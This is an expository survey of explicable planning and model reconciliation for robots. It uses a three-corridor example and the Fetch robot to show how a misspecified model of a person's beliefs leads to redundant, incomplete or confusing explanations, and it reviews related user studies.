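# When a robot is wrong about what people expect: failures of explicable planning and explanation under a misspecified human model

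## What does a robot assume about the person watching it, and how can it be wrong?

Explicable planning and model reconciliation are two methods for making a robot's behaviour understandable to a person who watches it or works alongside it. In explicable planning, the robot chooses a plan close to the one the person expects. In model reconciliation, the robot keeps the plan it judges best and explains it by correcting the person's beliefs that made the plan look strange. Both methods come from automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that develops programs to find sequences of actions that reach a goal. Researchers at Arizona State University, including Subbarao Kambhampati, Sarath Sreedharan and Tathagata Chakraborti, developed much of the formal theory.

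Both methods also require the robot to estimate what a person believes about it, whether it is trying to do what she expects or to correct what she gets wrong. The robot has no direct access to her beliefs. Its estimate may come from a designer's guess or from earlier interactions, and it may be wrong. The resulting failures range from tedious, such as explaining something she already knew, to serious, such as choosing a plan she believes is impossible.

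### Plans and their costs

A planning program, or planner, works from a model of its task. In the textbook *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024), this model consists of fluents, a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. Fluents are facts that can be true or false at a given moment, such as "the robot is in room 1" or "the corridor is clear". Each action has a cost, preconditions that must hold before the robot can carry it out, and effects that make some fluents true and others false. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if every action is possible when its turn comes and the last one leaves the goal satisfied. A valid plan is optimal if no other valid plan costs less.

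The same plan can have different costs in different models. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, and C*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in M. *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) sets C(π, M) to the sum of the action costs if π reaches the goal in M, and to infinity if it does not. The same measure therefore covers both plans that the person watching would think wasteful and plans she would think impossible.

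In the running example, a robot has to get from one room to another through a short corridor with a cost of 4, a middle one with a cost of 6 or a long one with a cost of 9. Rubble blocks the short corridor, and the robot has seen the rubble. In the robot's own model, the short route therefore has infinite cost, and the optimal plan is to take the middle corridor.

### Three models of one robot

A supervisor watching a robot on a screen has her own picture of what it can do, where it starts, what its goal is and what its actions cost. This picture is her mental model of the robot. The robot uses an estimate of her mental model, called the assumed model, to compute its plans and explanations. R stands for the robot's own model, H for the human's mental model and A for the assumed model.

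The literature does not always distinguish H from A. The textbook by Sreedharan and colleagues gives the estimate, A, its own symbol, marked with a tilde. *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, introduces the same distinction but then uses one symbol for both because "this is all the robot has access to". One symbol is enough for programming the robot, since the software can calculate only with A. But it leaves no way to write down that A and H differ, which matters to anyone who wants to know whether the supervisor will understand the robot.

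Even a good assumed model doesn't literally describe how a person thinks. Sreedharan and colleagues note in their 2021 paper that nobody carries a formal planning language around in their head. Their A is a copy of the robot's own planning problem with some entries changed, and it is used to predict what the person expects. A may also differ from the truth, because R itself can be wrong. A robot can explain its plan only in terms of what its own model contains. In the corridor example R is correct, so all the problems come from the other two models.

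The supervisor knows that rubble blocks the short corridor. She also wrongly believes that rubble blocks the middle one, so she expects the robot to take the long corridor at a cost of 9. In the robot's assumed model, however, she believes that all three corridors are clear, as they were on the original floor plan. An assumed model that differs from the mental model in this way is misspecified.

### Doing what the person expects

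Chakraborti and colleagues call a plan explicable if the robot can execute it and its cost in the person's model is close to the cost of the best plan there. The second condition yields an inexplicability score, which is the plan's cost in the model used to judge it minus the cost of the best plan in that model. A score of 0 means that the plan is as good as any the person could have thought of. Other versions compare the plans themselves instead of their costs, for instance by how many actions they share.

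An explicable planner picks the plan with the lowest score among those the robot can execute. It has to calculate the score on A, but whether the plan is explicable depends on H.

| Corridor | Cost if clear | Robot's model | Assumed model | Mental model | Score by assumed model | Score by mental model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | blocked | clear | blocked | 0 | infinite |
| Middle | 6 | clear | clear | blocked | 2 | infinite |
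| Long | 9 | clear | clear | clear | 5 | 0 |

The short corridor would score 0 by the assumed model, but the robot cannot get through it. That leaves the middle corridor at 6 − 4 = 2 and the long one at 9 − 4 = 5, so the robot takes the middle one. It predicts that the supervisor will see this choice as only slightly wasteful, but she believes the middle corridor is impassable. She expected the robot to take the long corridor, which it rejected as the more surprising choice, even though its total of 9 was only 3 more than the middle corridor's.

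The same problem arises under a different definition of explicable planning. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) defines the most basic version as finding the lowest-cost plan that is valid in both the robot's model and the observer's. If the robot checks plans against A, its estimate of the observer's model, the middle and long corridors both qualify, and the middle one has the lower cost. Under H, the observer's actual model, only the long corridor qualifies. Some explicable planners have no explicit A. The textbook describes a method that learns from people's feedback how they label a robot's behaviour, then plans with the learned labels as a proxy. Those labels are still an estimate, and they are harder to inspect than an explicit model.

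### Changing what the person expects

In model reconciliation, the robot answers the question "Why this plan?", which Sreedharan and colleagues interpret as "Why this plan and not any other?" The robot has a plan π that is optimal in its own model, R. It looks for a set of corrections E that, once the person accepts them, make π optimal in the assumed model, A, as well. Each correction must bring A closer to R, which keeps the robot from inventing convenient falsehoods. If the person names a particular alternative (a "foil"), the corrections only need to make π better than that alternative.

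Explanations are judged by four properties. A complete explanation leaves the person unable to find a better plan than the robot's. A concise one makes few corrections to the person's model of the robot. A monotonic one stays complete no matter what other true facts she later learns about the robot. Computability is how easily the planner can find the explanation. Improving one property can worsen another, and four types of explanation trade them off differently.

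Their example is the Fetch, a real wheeled robot with one arm. It has to tuck its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. To move a block, the robot picks it up, tucks its arm, drives and puts the block down. A user who knows none of this expects the same plan without the tuck, which looks pointless to her. Her model differs from the robot's in three places: she does not know that moving requires a tucked arm, that moving requires a lowered torso, or that tucking the arm lowers the torso.

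A model patch explanation gives all the differences, three in this case. It is trivial to compute, and complete and monotonic by construction, but it can be very long. A plan patch explanation gives only the differences that concern actions in the plan. For the Fetch, these are the same three, because its plan includes both moving and tucking. In other cases, a plan patch can leave out the difference that matters. Suppose a supervisor believed all three corridors were clear. Her only error would concern the short corridor, which the robot's plan does not use, so the plan patch would be empty and she would still not know why the robot did not go that way.

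The minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan optimal in the user's model. For the Fetch, one fact is enough. Once the user knows that moving requires a tucked arm, the four-step plan is the best she can find. But if she later hears that moving also requires a lowered torso, and still does not know that tucking lowers it, she will conclude that the robot should have crouched as a separate step. The minimally monotonic explanation is the shortest one that stays valid whatever other true facts she learns. For the Fetch it has two facts, that tucking lowers the torso and that moving requires a lowered torso. It does not include the fact that moving requires a tucked arm, so a minimally complete explanation need not be part of a minimally monotonic one, though it is never longer. There may be several equally short explanations of either type.

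How much the shorter explanations save depends on the task. In benchmark problems, Sreedharan and colleagues made artificial mental models by deleting parts of the robot's action model at random. The minimally complete explanation needed two or three of ten differences in Blocksworld, a toy problem of stacking blocks, one or two of ten in problems about a planetary rover, and four or five of five in a delivery domain. People's misunderstandings are unlikely to be random deletions, so these proportions are weak evidence about real users. In every case, the robot leaves out a fact because, according to A, the person already knows it or doesn't need it.

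### Mixing the two

The two methods combine. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, proposed plans that go part of the way towards the person's expectation and explain the rest. Such a balanced plan π, with its explanation E, minimises

|E| + α × (C(π, R) − C*(R)),

where |E| is the number of corrections and the bracket is the extra cost the robot bears for not following its own best plan. The plan must be one that the robot can execute, and it must be optimal in the person's model after the explanation. The constant α, which the designer sets, fixes how many corrections a unit of extra cost is worth. At α = 0 the robot ignores its own costs and chooses whatever needs the least explaining. When α is large it follows its own best plan and explains that.

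The corridor example shows this trade-off if the robot is right this time about the supervisor's beliefs and knows she thinks the middle corridor is blocked. It can take the long corridor and say nothing, for a total of 0 + 3α, or take the middle corridor and tell her it is clear, for a total of 1. Saying nothing gives the lower total when α is below 1/3, and telling her does above that.

Chakraborti and colleagues demonstrated the method on a robot searching a collapsed building, whose remote commander still had the old map and expected a route that no longer existed. At low α, the robot cleared rubble from a passage, which raised the plan's cost, and had to correct one fact in her map. At high α, it took its lowest-cost route and corrected three. One correction remained even at the lowest setting because no plan the robot could execute fully matched what she expected. On the maps prepared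 for participants, the robot's optimal plans cost 5.5 on average and needed 2.5 corrections, balanced plans cost 8.5 and needed one, and fully explicable plans cost 16 and needed none. These figures cover only the robot's side, and the formula has no term for the listener's effort, as Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge.

A robot can also explain through its actions. In *Expectation-Aware Planning*, the robot can open a door that the observer believed was locked, which corrects her belief. When Sreedharan and colleagues raised the cost of a message from 1 to 100, with an ordinary move costing 10, the planner switched from the lowest-cost route, which needed two messages, to a route through such a door, which needed only one.

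### Ways for the assumed model to be wrong

The simplest error is about which facts the person knows. The robot underestimates her knowledge if it assumes she lacks a fact she has, and overestimates it if it assumes she has a fact she lacks. The corridor robot does both. It assumes the supervisor does not know the short corridor is blocked, when she does, and that she knows the middle one is clear, when she does not. These errors do not offset each other. She is right about two of the three corridors, and the robot's model also has her right about two, but not the same two. A measure of how much she knows would therefore show no error.

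Besides the state of a building, a person can be wrong about an action's preconditions and effects, as the Fetch's user is, or about its cost. *Human-Aware Planning Revisited* leaves differences in cost for later work, while the 2021 paper treats cost as another entry that may differ between the two models. A robot that has the map right in A but the costs wrong will still misjudge which route looks best to her.

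The scores above are also based on the assumption that the person finds the optimal plan given her beliefs. Sreedharan and colleagues state this assumption, that the human plans as well as the planner does, and suggest ways to loosen it, such as accepting any plan within some margin of optimal. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in the survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, distinguish two reasons a person may be puzzled: she may hold a different model, or she may hold the same model and be unable to work out the same answer. With three corridors nobody needs help, but with forty she may well doubt an optimal route even though all her beliefs are correct, and correcting her beliefs will not help. There is some sign of this in the study that accompanied balanced plans, where participants asked for an explanation about a third of the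 time even when the plan was the best one on their own map.

The robot's estimate of a person's model can also use concepts that the person doesn't have. The basic framework assumes that each action in the robot's model corresponds to one in the person's. But if a supervisor's picture of the building doesn't include corridor width, she has no belief about whether the robot fits through, and any model that assigns her one is wrong. *Human-Aware Planning Revisited* describes a method for cases where the person has a simplified version of the robot's model. The robot builds a set of simplified models, each with some fluents (state properties) removed, and uses the alternative plans that the person proposes to infer which one matches hers. It then tells her about the missing properties until her alternatives no longer work in her updated model. The textbook also covers robots whose learned internal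 representations have no counterpart in human words and must first be translated into concepts that the person supplies.

The robot may also be wrong about what goal the person thinks it has. Suppose the supervisor thinks the robot is going to its charging station, but it is going to a different room and can take any of three corridors. All three will look odd to her, and the robot's scores compare routes to a destination she does not have in mind. The formalism lets an explanation add or remove a goal, but the robot can use this to correct her only if A already includes her mistake about the goal.

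Finally, the assumed model may describe a different person, or the same person at an earlier time. In another of the rescue scenarios, the robot has two human teammates, a commander outside and a colleague in the building. Both wrongly think one passage is clear and another is closed, but the colleague also wrongly thinks a third is impassable, so they expect different plans. If the robot used its model of the commander for the colleague, it would assume he knows the third passage is open. The robot can avoid this mistake by giving one explanation that accounts for everyone's beliefs (a conformant explanation), as long as it has those beliefs right.

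In the rescue scenario, everyone starts with the same blueprint, but their beliefs about the building diverge as the robot discovers changes. The person learns things too. When she learns from the robot's actions, as with the door, the designer has to decide what she will infer. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest rules of thumb, for instance that a person who sees an action produce a result will believe that the condition for that result held. They advise keeping such rules modest, so that the robot does not assume that an observer will reason backwards through the entire plan. Each rule updates A automatically, but the procedure does not check whether H has changed in the same way.

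### The assumption that the robot knows the mental model

The early formulations set aside the possibility that the robot's model of the person is wrong. The 2017 paper on balanced plans assumes, in a footnote, that the human mental model is known and that the human has the same computing power as the planner. *Expectation-Aware Planning* assumes that the robot is fully aware of the observer's beliefs. In the 2021 paper, Sreedharan and colleagues call exact knowledge of the mental model the primary assumption of the basic framework and say it is hard to achieve in practice. When they test explanations on people, they leave estimating the mental model out of scope as a learning problem. The definitions are sound under these assumptions, but when a planner reports "complete" or "explicable", these properties are relative to A, the model it assumes. They hold for the supervisor only where A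 agrees with H, the supervisor's actual model, on whatever bears on the plan.

Chakraborti and colleagues consider the case where the robot's approximation of the human model is wrong, and call the real model an "unknown unknown". They write that reconciliation will not work in this case because the robot does not know what it does not know. If the person is still dissatisfied after an explanation, they argue, the robot can conclude that its estimate must be wrong and seek more information. That conclusion may be mistaken, because a person who cannot follow the reasoning will be just as dissatisfied as one whose beliefs the robot has misjudged, and the paper does not model the person's computing ability. The approach also depends on the person saying that she is dissatisfied.

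A more systematic relaxation gives the robot a set of candidate models, called the completion set, instead of a single one. The designer marks the entries the robot is unsure about, and each way of settling them gives one candidate. In the rescue demonstration there are four such entries, two about passages and two about the robot's use of its hands, which makes 2⁴ = 16 candidates. The formalism assumes that one of the sixteen is the commander's real mental model. If she is also wrong about a fifth thing, none of the candidates matches her model, and the whole set is misspecified just as a single wrong estimate would be. For example, the corridor robot might be unsure whether the supervisor has heard about the rubble in the short corridor, and keep one candidate where she has and one where she has not. Both candidates assume she believes the middle corridor is clear, so both are wrong if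 she does not.

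## Why would a robot explain something the person already knows?

Suppose the supervisor in the corridor example already knows that rubble blocks the short corridor and that the middle one is clear. She expects the robot to take the middle one, and it does. But the robot underestimates her knowledge. It assumes she is thinking of the original floor plan, with the short corridor open, so it tells her about the rubble before setting off.

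Telling her something she already knows does not change her mental model. Model reconciliation treats a model as a set of entries, and each correction adds or removes one, so adding an entry the set already contains has no effect. She expects the same plan as before, and its inexplicability score is still 0. Listening to the message takes time, though, and may reduce her patience and her trust in the robot.

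Underestimating what a person knows can do more damage when the robot has shortened its explanation to fit that estimate. For example, if the Fetch's user already knows about the lowered torso, the one-fact explanation leaves her expecting a separate crouch.

### Assuming ignorance

Some robots underestimate people by design. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest in their textbook that a robot with no information about its user can assume she holds a simplified version of its own model, or even an empty one in which every plan looks possible. If she knows more than the robot assumes, its explanations still work, but they may include things she already knows.

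In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025), a household robot keeps a list for each of its actions of what the user would expect it to do next. If its next action isn't on the list, the robot explains the action and adds it. A robot that starts with empty lists therefore explains each pair of consecutive actions the first time it occurs, however obvious. The designer can avoid some of these explanations by filling in common pairs beforehand, such as opening a door and going through it.

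Over weeks or months, the robot also needs to remember what it has already said. In *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025) use a language model to extract concepts from earlier explanations and store them for each user. The system estimates the chance that the user still remembers a concept as e^(−λt), where t is the time since she heard it and λ is a forgetting rate that the designer sets. It shortens the explanation when the chance is high. In simulated conversations with a kitchen robot and a hospital patrol robot, the best version wrote a full explanation first, then trimmed it only if the user had relevant knowledge. Gebellí and colleagues left the effect on real users to future work. Their system also records only what the robot has told the user, so the robot will still explain the rubble if she has already heard about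 it from a colleague.

### Covering every possibility

A robot that accounts for uncertainty in its estimate of the person's model may, as a precaution, explain facts the person already knows. *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) gives a method for this. It represents the estimate as an annotated model, in which the designer can mark preconditions or effects of actions, or facts about the starting state or the goal, as only possible. Each possible entry f has a probability p(f) of being in the person's real model. With k such entries, there are 2^k candidate models, which form the completion set. The probability of a candidate is the product of p(f) for each possible entry it includes and 1 − p(f) for each one it leaves out.

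The robustness of an explanation E is the total probability of the candidates in which it works:

robustness(E) = Σ P(M), over every candidate M for which C(π, M + E) = C*(M + E).

Here M + E is the candidate after the corrections, and the condition is that the robot's plan π is then optimal. An explanation with a robustness of 1 is a conformant explanation.

In the corridor example, the robot might estimate a probability of 0.5 that the supervisor thinks the short corridor is clear and 0.8 that she thinks the middle one is. It plans to take the middle corridor and could tell her two facts.

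| What she may believe | Probability | Say nothing | Say the short one is blocked | Say the middle one is clear | Say both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both clear | 0.4 | fails | works | fails | works |
| Only the short one clear | 0.1 | fails | fails | fails | works |
| Only the middle one clear | 0.4 | works | works | works | works |
| Neither clear | 0.1 | fails | fails | works | works |
| Robustness | | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 |

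Only an explanation that includes both facts is conformant. If she believes that neither corridor is clear, as in the original example, she hears one fact she needs and one she already knows. A robot that accepted a robustness of 0.8 would tell her only about the short corridor, which she already knows about, and leave out the middle one.

The product formula treats the uncertain entries as independent. In a real building they may not be, since a supervisor who has missed one report of damage has probably missed others. Any such dependence matters for a robot that accepts a robustness below 1, but not for a conformant explanation, which has to work in every candidate, however unlikely.

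A robot can tell people things they already know even when it knows exactly what everyone believes. Sreedharan and colleagues treat a group of listeners as one uncertain listener. Entries in everyone's model count as certain, and entries in only some models count as possible. In the rescue scenario with a commander outside and a colleague in the building, the single explanation for both has three corrections. One of them, that the path from P4 to P5 is clear, is included only for the colleague, because the commander already knows it. The robot could explain to each of them separately, but this would take more computing and more talking. Sreedharan and colleagues also worry that teammates who hear different accounts will be confused.

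### Two models instead of sixteen

Finding even one minimally complete explanation is slow, because the robot has to solve a planning problem for every set of corrections it considers. Repeating the search for each candidate human model multiplies the work and doesn't guarantee one explanation that fits them all, since the shortest explanation for one model may fail for another.

Sreedharan and colleagues avoid most of this work by checking only the two extreme candidates. In the most permissive model, M⁺, every possible helpful effect occurs and none of the possible preconditions or harmful effects apply. The starting state includes every possible fact, and the goal is as small as possible. The least permissive model, M⁻, is the reverse. If the plan is optimal in M⁺ and can be carried out in M⁻, it is optimal in every candidate.

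Any plan that works in a candidate M also works in M⁺, where everything is easier, so the best plan in M⁺ costs no more than the best plan in M (C*(M⁺) ≤ C*(M)). The robot's plan π works in M⁻, where everything is hardest, so it works in M too. Action costs are the same in all the candidates, so π costs the same in M as in M⁺. Since π is optimal in M⁺, that cost is C*(M⁺), and no plan in M can be cheaper. The proof assumes that preconditions only require facts to be true, never false. If an action required a corridor to be blocked, adding a clear corridor could make the task harder.

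In the corridor example, all three corridors are clear in M⁺, so taking the short one is better than the robot's plan. In M⁻ the short and middle corridors are both blocked, so the robot's plan is impossible. Telling her that the short corridor is blocked corrects M⁺, and telling her that the middle one is clear corrects M⁻. On larger problems, the search also applies each correction to both models, until no other plan is better in M⁺ and the robot's plan is possible in M⁻. Checking the plan in M⁺ requires solving a planning problem, but checking it in M⁻ only requires running through its steps.

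With two candidates, the shortcut took 11.1 seconds, and treating each candidate separately took 11.0. With sixteen, the shortcut took 292 seconds compared with 936, but nearly five minutes on a 12-core workstation is still a long time for a commander to wait for an answer.

In the rescue example with sixteen candidates, the robot has to get from P1 to P5. The two passages it is unsure about run from P1 to P9 and from P4 to P5. The conformant explanation consists of three corrections:

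- The robot cannot use its hands.
- Clearing rubble requires hands.
- The path from P1 to P9 is not clear.

Sreedharan and colleagues point out that the commander already knew clearing rubble requires hands. The correction about the path may also be redundant, because they describe her as believing that the path from P1 to P9 is unusable.

To measure how often a robot explains something the person may already know, researchers took five problems from each of three standard planning domains: Blocksworld, logistics and the planetary rover. For each problem, they deleted five random entries from the robot's model to create the person's true model. They then marked random entries as uncertain, keeping the true model among the possible ones. Over the 15 problems, the conformant explanations contained 56 corrections. Of these, 31 concerned conditions the robot was sure about, and the other 25 were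 hedges, any of which the person might already have known. Logistics had the most hedges, at 13 of 24 corrections, and the rover problems had the fewest, at 4 of 14.

### Asking first

One way to reduce the hedging is to penalize corrections about uncertain entries more heavily in the search, so that the robot uses them only when nothing else will do, which is sometimes the case. The alternative is a conditional explanation, in which the robot asks about an uncertain belief and uses the answer to decide what to say next. In the corridor example, it would ask the supervisor whether she knows that the short corridor is blocked. If she says yes, it would tell her only that the middle one is clear.

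A conditional explanation is a tree with a branch for each answer, and the robot has to decide which questions are worth asking. Suppose that one answer means that nothing needs explaining, while the other leaves three corrections to make. The standard search algorithm, AO*, adds up the costs of both branches and gets 0 + 3 = 3. That is no better than giving the three corrections straight away, and it is worse once the question itself has a cost. Sreedharan and colleagues discount the more expensive branch by a factor γ:

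cost = min(a, b) + γ × max(a, b),

where a and b are the costs of the two branches. With γ = 0.4, the value in their tests, the question costs 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and the robot asks it. At γ = 0 the search would look only at the more favourable answer.

They also devised a faster method, the anytime explanation. The robot guesses about whatever it is unsure of, finds an explanation that works if those guesses are right, and then asks the person to confirm them. If a guess is wrong, it rules out the possibilities that conflict with the person's answer and continues searching. The totals and averages below cover the 15 problems, with the anytime method stopped at its first solution.

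| Type of explanation | Corrections | Questions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformant | 56 | 0 | 69 seconds |
| Conditional | 49 | 25 | 113 seconds |
| Anytime | 41 | 40 | 17 seconds |

By asking 25 questions, the robot avoided seven corrections. In 13 of the 15 problems, it asked exactly as many questions as the conformant explanation had hedges, which suggests that it was mostly asking about the same facts. If so, only about one in four hedges told these simulated people something they already knew. This is a rough estimate, since the two searches may choose different corrections.

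Sreedharan and colleagues describe the anytime explanations as longer. These explanations contained more corrections than the conditional ones in six of the 15 problems, but overall the anytime method gave fewer corrections and asked more questions. If questions and corrections count equally, the anytime method needed 81 messages, the conditional one 74 and the conformant one 56. By this measure, the conformant robot took up the least of the person's time, even though it risked telling them things they already knew. Answering a question may be easier or harder than taking in a correction. The tests could not show which, because the program read the answers off the person's true model.

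Questions also let the robot stop early, without correcting the person's other mistakes, once an answer shows that the plan already looks optimal to her. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that this could be seen as lying by omission, but add that people also choose what to mention when they explain something.

### Whether repetition costs trust

The argument for asking first is that redundant explanations are annoying and may reduce trust. Sreedharan and colleagues make this claim in both the 2018 paper and the textbook, but don't test it in either. A direct test would involve telling some people a fact they demonstrably know, withholding it from others, and keeping everything else the same. The closest studies usually vary the length or frequency of explanations instead.

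Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, comes closest. His online study, with 104 usable responses, used a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, each programmed with explicit goals and beliefs. One group received full explanations of what the machine did. A second received short, contrastive explanations, which give only the reasons for choosing one action over a particular alternative, and a third received none. People given contrastive explanations trusted the machines more than people given full ones, with medians of 3.5 and 3.0 on a five-point scale for the pancake robot. People given full explanations trusted the machines no more than people given none, and in two of the six scenarios they were significantly less confident that the machine had done the right thing.

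Participants already knew much of what the full explanations contained. In one scenario, they read that the robot had no mixer and mixed the ingredients by hand. The full explanation was that it wanted to make pancake mix, wanted to make pancakes and had no mixer. But the contrastive explanation, that it had no mixer, also repeated something they had just read, and the contrastive group was no less confident than the group without explanations. Repetition alone therefore doesn't seem to have been the problem. Winikoff suspects that the problem was length or complexity. He also cites a study by Kaptein and colleagues (2019) of a health app for children with diabetes, in which explanations made users less likely to follow the app's advice. They speculated that the explanations may have told users what they already knew.

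Frequent explanations may also tire people. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) compared explanation styles for a robot steering around obstacles. The 12 participants were less satisfied with high-frequency explanations than with moderately frequent ones (3.26 against 3.74). They also trusted the robot less when it gave high-frequency explanations, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

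The evidence on annoyance is a little better. Before designing their household robot, Wang and colleagues asked 33 people to rate explanations of surprising behaviour in a kitchen. Explanations that gave only the key circumstances scored 4.38 out of 5 for usefulness, those with an added redundant action scored 4.06, and those that listed the robot's beliefs at length scored 3.88. Wang and colleagues report no significance test for these differences. They also found that each extra point of surprise, on a five-point scale, roughly tripled the odds that a person wanted an explanation. A supervisor who already knows about the rubble is not surprised by the detour, so she probably doesn't want it explained.

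In *Explainable agency* (2024), which compared simple and complex explanations, one defence expert complained that the longer version repeated facts and made trivial inferences, and all the experts wanted explanations to leave out common knowledge. In *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), people shown two explanations of a schedule preferred the shorter one, and their preference was stronger when the difference in length was greater. Neither study separates facts people already knew from facts they didn't care about.

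Longer explanations also took participants more time to use in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), while their accuracy changed little. Timing may matter too. *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) reports that people found an explanation less demanding when the robot spread it over the course of the plan.

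A redundant fact might also mislead the person, because people tend to assume that a speaker has a reason for mentioning something. Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Tetlock and Boettger in which participants predicted, for example, a student's grades from a description of him. Adding irrelevant details made their predictions less extreme, apparently because they assumed the details mattered. A supervisor who hears again about the short corridor may likewise wonder what she has missed. The planning formalism cannot represent this effect because it treats a repeated fact as no change.

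Some redundant explanations may matter less in practice. In a study of AI-generated answers, *Trust Me on This* (2026), some participants ignored explanations of topics they felt they understood, though a talking robot would be harder to ignore than text on a screen. Zhang and Zakershahrak (2019), in *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming*, argue that some redundancy can help people understand, but they did not test this on users.

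## Why can a true explanation miss what confused the person?

In the original corridor example, the supervisor believes that rubble blocks both the short and the middle corridor, and the robot sets off towards the middle one. The robot assumes she thinks all three are clear, so it concludes that she lacks only one fact and tells her that the short corridor is blocked. This explanation lowers the plan's inexplicability score from 2 to 0 in the assumed model, but it doesn't change her actual mental model, because she already knew about the short corridor. She still thinks the middle one is impassable, so the score there remains infinite.

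The robot wrongly assumes she knows the middle corridor is clear, so it leaves that fact out of its explanation. She may end up more confused than before, because the robot has mentioned one pile of rubble but is driving towards what she believes is another.

### Longer explanations with the same gap

Switching to the model patch explanation, which gives every difference at once, would not help. The robot can only list differences between its own model and the assumed model, and here there is just one, so the explanation would be the same sentence about the short corridor. The minimally monotonic explanation would not help either, because its search considers only facts on which those two models differ, and they agree on the state of the middle corridor.

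To be safe from this error, the robot has to ignore the assumed model and state its whole model, that the short corridor is blocked and the middle and long ones are clear. Her beliefs about the corridors' condition will then match the robot's, whatever they were before, so the robot's best plan becomes the best plan in her model too. The robot also has to say that the list is complete, because she may believe something that neither the robot's model nor the assumed model includes, such as that the robot needs a permit to enter the middle corridor. Hearing which corridors are blocked or clear will not remove that belief.

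A robot can state everything about three corridors in a few seconds, but a robot with dozens of actions would have to recite hundreds of conditions and effects, which short explanations are meant to avoid. Even the full list would correct only errors about facts.

### Corrections that make a plan look worse

A true but partial correction can do harm. In the Fetch example, adding one more true fact invalidated a minimally complete explanation.

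Suppose the robot in the example also overestimates the user, wrongly assuming she knows that tucking the arm lowers the torso. It then has only two facts to tell her, that moving requires a tucked arm and that moving requires a lowered torso. If every action costs 1, the plan's score is 1, because she expects three steps and sees four.

| What the robot tells her | Score by assumed model | Score by mental model |
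|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Moving requires a tucked arm | 0 | 0 |
| Moving requires a lowered torso | 0 | infinite |
| Both facts (the model patch explanation) | 0 | infinite |

If she hears only that the torso must be down, she finds no step in the plan that lowers it, because she does not know that tucking lowers it. The plan, which had looked slightly wasteful to her, now looks impossible. The model patch explanation has the same effect, although both of its facts are true and relevant.

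Either fact alone is a minimally complete explanation in the assumed model, and the definition gives the robot no reason to prefer the one that works. In an earlier study by Sreedharan and colleagues, people sometimes interpreted formally equivalent explanations differently and tended to prefer those about the effects of actions. Here the fact the user needs is an effect, but the robot leaves it out because it assumes she already knows it.

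### The order of the facts

Robots give explanations one fact at a time, so the listener passes through several intermediate models. Suppose the supervisor thinks the short corridor is clear and the middle one is blocked, when the reverse is true, and the robot knows what she believes. If it first tells her that the short corridor is blocked, she expects it to take the long one, then changes her mind again when she hears that the middle one is clear. If it first tells her that the middle corridor is clear, she still expects it to take the short one, and changes her mind only once, when she hears that the short one is blocked.

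*Order Matters* (Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues, 2020) gives an everyday example. Amy suggests a trip to the outlet shops. Monica replies that her car is ready, then that the rain will stop soon, and only then that today is a holiday and the shops are closed. All three statements are true, but the first two encourage Amy in a plan that the third rules out.

Zakershahrak and colleagues treat the effort of following an explanation as a sum, with one term for each correction. Each term compares the listener's model before and after the correction on several features, some of which capture how much her expected plan changes. To find out how much each feature matters, they collected explanations from people and used inverse reinforcement learning to fit the weights that made the order in which people gave the corrections most likely. The features that capture plan changes received strong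 weights in both a scavenger hunt and an escape room. They conclude that people revise their expected plan during an explanation instead of waiting for the end. They also report that explanations in the learned order led to better task performance and lower cognitive load than two baseline methods.

The calculation starts from the robot's assumed model of the listener. If that model is wrong, the robot will predict the wrong changes of mind, and an order of explanation chosen to avoid a change of mind may cause one.

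### All the facts and still no answer

A person may know every fact in the robot's model and still be unable to see that the plan is best, like the supervisor with a perfect map of forty corridors. Correcting her beliefs cannot help, since they are all true.

In *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati address this gap by simplifying the model the robot uses to explain its decision, so that the person has less to reason about. For the building, the robot might leave out corridors that could not be part of any short route.

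Another method lets the person test the plan herself. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) covers questions of the form "Why A rather than B?", where A is in the plan and B is what she expected. The planner turns B into a constraint, such as requiring the route to use the east stairs. It then finds a plan under that constraint and checks that the plan is valid in the original model. She can compare the two plans, add another constraint and ask again. B does not have to be a complete plan, so she can ask even if she has only a hunch about the stairs.

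This method doesn't use an assumed human model, so it can't fail because that model is wrong. But it does assume that the user knows the planning model and the plan. It therefore suits the supervisor with the perfect map, but not the supervisor in the original example. If she asked why the robot took the middle corridor rather than the long one, she would learn that the long one has a cost of 9 and the middle one 6. She already knew that, and is confused because she thinks the middle corridor is impassable.

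### The alternative she has in mind

People who ask for an explanation usually have an alternative in mind, and the robot may guess the wrong one. The robot told the supervisor about the short corridor, which ruled out an alternative she was not considering. A minimally complete explanation is supposed to avoid this problem by making the plan at least as good as every alternative, but it does so only in the assumed model, where the long corridor was never a serious candidate.

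An explanation that addressed the alternative she had in mind would be short and relevant, but the evidence that such contrastive explanations help people is mixed. The user study in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020) found that contrastive explanations of a robot's route improved understanding and reduced the burden on the reader. Giving only selected reasons saved time but reduced understanding. Winikoff's participants trusted machines more after contrastive explanations than after full ones.

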